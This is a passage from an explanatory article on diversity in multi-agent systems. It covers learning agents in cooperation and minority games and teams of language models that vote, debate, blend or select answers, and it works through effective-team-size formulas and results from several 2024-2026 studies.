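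b × (variance of the cooperation probabilities) − 2c

is positive, and less when it is negative. The average does not appear in the formula.

Suppose half the agents always cooperate and half never do. An agent that cooperates in the first round has a 0.5 chance of meeting a cooperator, and if it does, they stay together. Otherwise it draws a new partner, which cooperates with probability 0.5. Its partner in the second round therefore cooperates with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. An agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, which cooperates with probability 0.5. The difference, 0.25, equals the variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities.

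If instead every agent cooperates half the time, the average is the same, but the second partner cooperates with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does. Keeping a partner is worthwhile only if some partners are better than others. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the formula gives 0.55 for the divided population and −0.2 for the uniform one.

The average still matters indirectly, since a population in which almost everyone defects cannot have a high variance. Designers also don't have to build in the variety. In simulations where every agent started with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, a higher learning rate made chance differences grow until a group of cooperators formed. This may also be how Leung and Turrini's identical learners came to cooperate.

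*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies differences in learning rate without partner selection. In its simulations, 2,500 agents all play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with one another. Each agent has a probability p of cooperating after its opponent cooperates (reciprocity) and a probability q of cooperating after its opponent defects (forgiveness). It repeatedly shifts both in the direction that most increases its own payoff. Every agent in one population has a learning rate of 0.2, while the rates in the other range from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average.

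The uniform population ended in constant defection, with payoffs near zero. The varied population came close to the highest possible payoff for the group. Its agents almost always returned cooperation and forgave about half of all defections, a strategy called generous tit-for-tat.

Cooperating more raises an agent's payoff only against opponents for whom p − q exceeds c/b, which was 0.5 here. If an opponent has p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the agent gives up 0.5 for each extra act of cooperation and gets back 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Few opponents respond this strongly at the start, so all agents begin to lower both probabilities. Fast learners soon defect almost all the time. Learning against them reduces forgiveness but barely changes reciprocity, so slow learners that still reciprocate continue to do so. These slow learners then do well with one another, and the rest of the population gradually learns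 to reciprocate too.

The average learning rate cannot explain the difference, and giving everyone a lower rate should mainly slow the same decline. A uniform population also learned to cooperate when Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to its updates. For given settings, the outcome was almost certain with 1,000 agents, but groups of ten sometimes cooperated and sometimes did not.

### Avoiding the crowd

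In a minority game, an odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two options, such as two roads, and those who pick the less crowded one win. If everyone responds to a traffic jam by switching roads, the jam moves with them. Wong, Lim and Gao showed in *Multi-agent Cooperation in Diverse Population Games* (2004) how varied starting preferences prevent this.

Each agent has two randomly chosen policies that pick a side based on which side won recently. It keeps a score for each policy and follows the higher-scoring one. Agents with the same two policies update their scores identically, so without initial differences they all switch at once. Wong and colleagues gave each agent a random initial bias towards one of its policies. If a policy loses a point each time its alternative gains one, an agent with a bias of 1 switches after one such round, and an agent with a bias of 9 after five.

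The biases average zero, so the varied population does not favour either option more than the uniform population does. Wong and colleagues define diversity as the variance of the biases divided by the number of agents. Over a wide range, doubling diversity halves the variance in how many agents choose each side. At a diversity of 10, their formula implies that in a game with 1,001 agents, the number choosing one side typically varies by about 2, compared with about 16 if the agents tossed coins.

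At extreme levels of diversity, the number on each side varies by less than one agent, so there is almost nothing left to gain. Adaptation also slows, because many rounds may pass before any agent's scores change enough to make it switch.

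## Teams of language models

In most of the experiments so far, agents became alike or different while they learned together. Language models usually join a team only after training, and they do not learn from the team's results. Whoever assembles the team therefore has to supply the diversity, by choosing different models or giving copies of one model different instructions. Some diversity also arises by chance, because a language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time.

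Copies can still be useful for dividing up a job. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested teams of up to five copies on sets of twenty programming subtasks. Teams worked about 2.2 times as fast as one agent when eighteen of the subtasks were independent, but extra agents saved almost no time when sixteen depended on one another.

Most research on diversity concerns a different kind of team, in which every agent answers the same question and the team combines the answers. Poppy could compare its solvers' routes by length, but an essay or a diagnosis is harder to check, so a team of language models has to vote, blend the answers or let a judge choose one.

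### Why copies add little

Suppose three agents vote on yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as one agent.

Most teams lie between these extremes. Their effective team size is the number of independent agents whose average would be equally reliable. To calculate it, score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let v be the variance of one agent's score and r the correlation between two agents' scores. The average score of N agents then has a variance of v × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N, while the average of n independent agents has a variance of v / n. Setting these equal gives

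n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

| Agents | Effective size at r = 0.8 | Effective size at r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| 8 | 1.21 | 2.11 |
| 30 | 1.24 | 2.38 |
| Unlimited | 1.25 | 2.50 |

The effective size cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the average correlation between agents, so two agents with a correlation of 0.4 have a larger effective size than any number of agents with a correlation of 0.8. Mixing models raises the effective size by lowering the average correlation. For example, in a team with four copies each of two models, the correlation might be 0.8 between copies and 0.4 between different models. Each agent's average correlation with its seven teammates is then (3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.4) / 7 = 0.57, and the team's effective size is 1.6.

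A larger effective size does not always make a vote more accurate. If three independent agents are each right 40 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority vote is right 35 per cent of the time. With many possible answers, voting can still help such agents, because their wrong votes may be spread across enough different answers for the right one to win.

### Thirty agents in a debate

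In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured how quickly teams of language models reach such a limit. The title refers to a finding published in 1913 that groups pulling a rope achieve less per person as they grow. In the main experiments, each agent answered a question alone and then revised its answer twice after reading its teammates' answers.

They calculated the effective number of different answers as 2^H, where H is the Shannon entropy of the team's answers in bits. This number is 1 if all the agents agree and 2 if they are evenly split between two answers. The table shows it for teams of thirty after debate. The uniform teams had only copies of Qwen2.5-7B, and the mixed teams had ten copies each of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models of similar size.

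| Test | Uniform team | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|
| Hard multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard) | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| Hard arithmetic word problems (GSM-Hard) | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 1.15 | 1.27 |

Mixing models increased the number of different answers in every test, but thirty agents still produced little more than one or two different answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna modelled the correlation r as a function of team size N, with r = c × N^(−β). If β is 0, the correlation stays constant and the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. In debates, β was close to 0 for both uniform and mixed teams, so mixing models raised this limit by lowering c but did not remove it.

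Part of this benefit may come from replacing Qwen, whose copies agree unusually often. On the science questions, c was 0.81 for uniform Qwen teams, 0.56 for mixed teams and 0.55 for uniform Llama teams, so the Llama teams had about the same limit as the mixed teams. On the multiple-choice questions, however, mixed teams had a lower c than uniform teams of any of the three models.

More varied answers also do not always make a team more accurate. In a control condition, agents revised their answers after seeing only their own previous answer. On the arithmetic problems, thirty copies of Qwen then gave 6.10 effective answers, compared with 1.79 after debate. Their votes were right 28.2 per cent of the time without debate and 26.4 per cent with it, but the difference was not significant. Both figures were well above the roughly 10 per cent the team had scored before any revision, so the improvement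 seems to come from reconsidering the question rather than from reading other agents' answers.

Debate can also leave every member of a team with the same wrong answer. This happened on 48 per cent of the science questions, and no voting method can correct it.

### Two different agents and sixteen copies

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for mixing in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of questions about arithmetic, logic, medicine and everyday knowledge. The agents were Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The teams either voted once or debated for four rounds before giving a final answer.

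Each team had one of four levels of diversity. For each team size, the researchers kept the number of calls to the models the same across levels. The table gives the accuracy of voting in per cent. A persona is an instruction such as "You are a careful logician".

| Level | Models | Personas | Agents needed to match 16 at level 1 | Accuracy at that size | Highest accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
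| 1 | Same | None | 16 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| 2 | Same | Different | 8 | 65.4 | 66.0 |
| 3 | Different | None | 4 | 67.3 | 71.5 |
| 4 | Different | Different | 2 | 67.7 | 76.9 |

Two agents with different models and personas did better than sixteen identical ones, both when they voted and when they debated (67.9 per cent against 65.5 in debate). The size of the advantage in voting is uncertain, because the paper's separate results for the seven sets average 72.5 per cent for what appears to be the same two-agent team.

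Crediting this voting result to diversity has a further problem. Two voters have no majority when they disagree. If ties are broken at random, a two-agent team is right exactly as often as its members are on average, however different their mistakes. It could then beat sixteen copies only because its members, with their personas, were individually better. The larger teams provide better evidence, since a majority can correct individual mistakes in them.

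Yang and colleagues measured diversity by converting the agents' written reasoning into embeddings and calculating K*, the effective number of lines of reasoning. K* is 1 if all the embeddings point in the same direction and equals the number of agents if the embeddings are all unrelated. Across their experiments, teams with a higher K* tended to be more accurate.

However, a larger increase in K* did not always bring a larger gain in accuracy. On a set of school science questions, personas alone raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 but increased voting accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Different models alone raised K* less, to 1.25, but increased accuracy by 2.5 points. Agents told to play different characters may write differently while making the same mistakes.

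A version of K* that counts only correct answers predicted accuracy much better. Yang and colleagues conclude that teams benefit from several routes to the right answer. But this version can also rise because more agents are right, so it would correlate with accuracy to some degree even if diversity had no effect.

### Mixed teams and their best member

The scores for levels 1 and 2 are averages over three uniform teams, one for each model. A mixed team can beat that average and still do worse than a team of copies of the best model. Someone who can test the models beforehand would want to know whether the mixed team beats the best model's team.

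Yang and colleagues give separate results for each model on the formal logic questions. All the teams below had personas, and "best uniform team" means the highest score among the three models for that size and method.

| Agents | Voting: best uniform team | Voting: mixed team | Debate: best uniform team | Debate: mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2 | 48.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| 4 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 44.4 | 53.2 |
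| 8 | 52.4 | 55.6 | 38.9 | 53.2 |
| 12 | 54.0 | 57.9 | 42.9 | 54.8 |
| 16 | 54.8 | 54.0 | 46.8 | 51.6 |

In voting, the mixed team scored between 1.6 points below and 4.0 points above the best uniform team. The scores move in steps of 0.8 points, which suggests about 126 questions, so a lead of 4.0 points is five questions. Choosing the best uniform team after seeing the results slightly favours the uniform team, but there is no sign here of the large advantage that the mixed team has over the average uniform team.

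The mixed team's lead was much larger in debate, at up to 14.3 points, mainly because debate made the uniform Qwen and Llama teams worse. With eight agents, the mixed team scored 53.2 after four rounds of debate, while eight Llama agents that only voted scored 52.4. The results suggest that mixing models protects a team from some of the harm of debate, but they do not show that a mixed debate is worth the extra computation.

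### Blending many answers into one

Voting is hard to use when each agent writes a different essay. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that combines the answers instead. Several models answer a request, and the models in the next layer read all these answers before writing their own. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an automatic judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers. A mixture of openly available models scored 65.1 per cent on it, compared with 57.5 per cent for GPT-4 Omni, one of the strongest models at the time.

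This result shows that a team can beat a strong single model, but the team also produces many more answers. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison by using six answers in each case and blending them in the same way with the same model. Its method, Self-MoA, takes all its answers from the best model.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, six language models scored between 25.4 and 53.1 on their own. Blending one answer from each model gave a score of 59.1, but blending six answers from the best model gave 65.7.

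In a second test, Li and colleagues made conditions more favourable to mixing by choosing three models with different strengths. One was best at general knowledge, one at predicting what computer code would do and one at mathematics. They compared 13 mixtures with six answers from the model that was best at each task. The same general-purpose model combined the answers in every case. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

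| Task | Best model, one answer | Best of 13 mixtures | Six answers from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| Code | 49.5 | 47.0 | 50.8 |
| Mathematics | 69.6 | 67.6 | 68.4 |

No mixture performed best on any task, although the difference in general knowledge was negligible. In mathematics, even a single answer from the specialist was better than either mixture, probably because the general-purpose model introduced errors when it combined the specialist's answers.

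Self-MoA had the advantage of using a model already known to suit each task. When the researchers combined the three kinds of question into one test, two of the mixtures outscored it, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points.

In more than 200 further experiments, results improved with both the average quality of the answers and their diversity. Quality mattered more, and the best results usually came from answers with high quality and fairly low diversity. Adding a different but weaker model therefore has a drawback, because the blend includes its mistakes as well as its ideas.

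### How good the chooser has to be

A judge that picks one answer can ignore the weak ones. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) argue in *When Agents Disagree* that whether diversity helps a team depends on how well the team picks an answer. They call this the selection bottleneck.

Their model uses three quantities. M is the average quality of a mixed team's answers, O is the average quality of the best answer in each set, and μ is the quality of an answer from the strongest single model. The chooser's skill, s, is 0 if it does no better than picking at random and 1 if it always finds the best answer. The quality of the chosen answer is then

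Q = M + s × (O − M).

Copies of the strongest model give the chooser nothing to work with if their answers are equally good, so their quality is μ whatever the value of s. The mixed team does better when M + s × (O − M) is greater than μ. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

s* = (μ − M) / (O − M).

For example, suppose the strongest model's answers are worth 8 points on average. A mixed team's answers are worth 7 on average, but the best answer in each set is worth 9 on average. The mixed team does better than the single model only if the chooser's skill is above (8 − 7) / (9 − 7) = 0.5. A chooser with a skill of 0.8 gets 8.6 points from the mixed team, but one with a skill of 0.2 gets 7.4, which is less than the single model's 8. If the mixed team's average is above the single model's, even a random choice from the team does better, and if the team's best answers average less than the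 single model's, no chooser can make mixing worthwhile.

If the best of several copies is worth 8.5 points, a skilled chooser also gains from having copies. With the same skill s for both teams, the condition for mixing becomes 7 + 2s > 8 + 0.5s, and the threshold for s rises to 0.67. Self-MoA's success suggests that copies can differ in useful ways, so the simple formula may overstate the advantage of mixing.

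Maryanskyy and colleagues tested teams of three on 42 tasks, including coding, creative writing and ethics. The uniform team was three copies of Claude Opus, and the strong mixed team was Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three other models judged each team's final answer against a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means the team did no better than that single answer.

| Team | Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
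|---|---|---|---|
| Strong mixed team | Judges choose one answer | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Strong mixed team | Members vote for the best answer | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Strong mixed team | Another model blends the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three copies of Claude Opus | Judges choose one answer | 0.512 | 0.500 |

With judges, the mixed team did clearly better than the copies, but its advantage disappeared with voting. This fits the idea that diversity is useful only when the method of selection is good enough.

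The original win rate exaggerates the benefit because the judges that chose the team's answer also scored it. If they share a preference for a certain style, they will choose answers in that style and then score them highly. The last column uses two judges that took no part in choosing. Under their scoring, the mixed team's lead over an even result shrank from 0.310 to 0.111, but the order of the methods stayed almost the same. A third independent judge rated nearly every comparison a tie, so the researchers left it out of this column.

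The comparison also does not show that the mixed team beats its best member. Claude Opus was the baseline for every task, but GPT-5.4 or Gemini might have produced better answers to many of them. A judge that always picked GPT-5.4 could then get a high win rate without any benefit from combining models. Maryanskyy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the team with the strongest individual model.

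They suggest that the selection bottleneck explains why earlier studies disagreed about Mixture-of-Agents. In their model, blending has a skill of about 0, so it should produce answers of about average quality. This explains only part of the disagreement. In the AlpacaEval test by Li and colleagues, the six members scored 37 on average and the best scored 53.1, while the blend scored 59.1. Blending can therefore add something that no single answer contains, even though it did badly in the 42 tasks.

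Surprisingly, replacing GPT-5.4 with the weaker Claude Haiku raised the win rate to 0.929, or 0.726 with the independent judges. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the swap also changed which companies' models were on the team. The result is a reason to test cheap models as team members, but not good evidence that weak members help.

### Choosing models that complement each other

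Choosing a team's members more carefully can also help it avoid weak answers. In *Which Models Work Well Together?*, Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected teams of three from eleven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave every model the same practice questions, then searched for a team with a high weighted total of three scores: average accuracy, how rarely the members fail on the same questions, and how differently they distribute probability over the possible answers. Accuracy has by far the largest weight.

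To compare two models' mistakes, they use Yule's Q, which depends on how often both are right (a), both are wrong (d), or only one is right (b and c):

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc).

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If both are right on 75 and both wrong on 15, each is right alone on 5, and Yule's Q is 0.96. If both are right on 62 and both wrong on 2, each is right alone on 18, and Q is −0.45. The second pair is more promising because at least one model is right on 98 of the questions. To compare the probabilities the models assign to the options, the method uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can be above zero even when two models choose the same option.

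The table gives the average accuracy of a single model and of teams of models on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. Each team averaged its members' probabilities for each option and chose the option with the highest average.

| Team of three | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random models | 69.97 |
| Best single model, asked three times, with a majority vote | 71.94 |
| Three most accurate models | 74.79 |
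| Models chosen for accuracy and complementarity | 75.45 |

Most of the other studies lack this comparison with the best member. Random mixtures did worse than the best model with three attempts, as the Self-MoA results would suggest. Carefully chosen mixtures did better on all seven sets. However, the methods of combining answers differed, and averaging probabilities uses information that a majority vote discards.

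Most of the gain came from combining three accurate models. The full method, which also measures complementarity, scored only 0.66 points higher than the three most accurate models, or 0.80 points higher (75.52 against 74.72) with a combining rule trained on the practice questions. Both methods chose the same team on four of the seven sets, and on the other three, complementarity raised accuracy by an average of 1.87 points. The average gain on six further sets was 0.31 points.

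These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, and both suggest that adding a weak model just for variety is a mistake. Teng and colleagues show that combining several strong models, when they are available, is a good alternative, at least for multiple-choice questions, where answers are easy to combine.

### Models that learn as a population

In all these teams, the models stay as they are. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, instead trained copies of one model to become different. Finetuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Their method uses three copies as generators, which give first answers, and three as critics, which revise them:

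1. The generators each answer a problem.
2. The critics read summaries of the other agents' answers and give revised ones. The majority's final answer counts as correct, even though nobody has checked it.
3. Each generator trains only on its own first answers that agree with the majority.
4. Each critic trains on discussions that reached the majority's answer, including some that began with a wrong answer and corrected it.
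5. The new models repeat the process.

Suppose one generator happens to solve more problems with algebra and another by trying out numbers. Each trains on its own successful answers, so it becomes more likely to use the same approach again. A single model trained on all the generators' answers could settle on the most common approach. Several generators can train on the same problem as long as they agree on the answer, whereas in Poppy only the best solver learns from each problem.

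Subramaniam and colleagues trained teams of language models on 500 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. Over five rounds, accuracy rose from 58.8 to 66.0 per cent for teams built from the model Phi-3 and from 22.5 to 28.2 per cent for teams built from Mistral. A single model trained on the answers from debates among models stopped improving after one round and then got worse. The researchers attribute this to its settling on a narrow range of responses.

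The population and the control differ in more than diversity. The population has six sets of trained weights, compared with one in the control, and half of the population's members specialise in correcting answers. A control population whose members kept their separate roles but all trained on the same pooled answers would isolate the effect of giving each model its own examples.

The method also depends on the copies making different mistakes from the start. If most of the copies reach the same wrong answer, the method treats that answer as correct, and the generators that gave it will train on it. Their next vote is then more likely to repeat the mistake.
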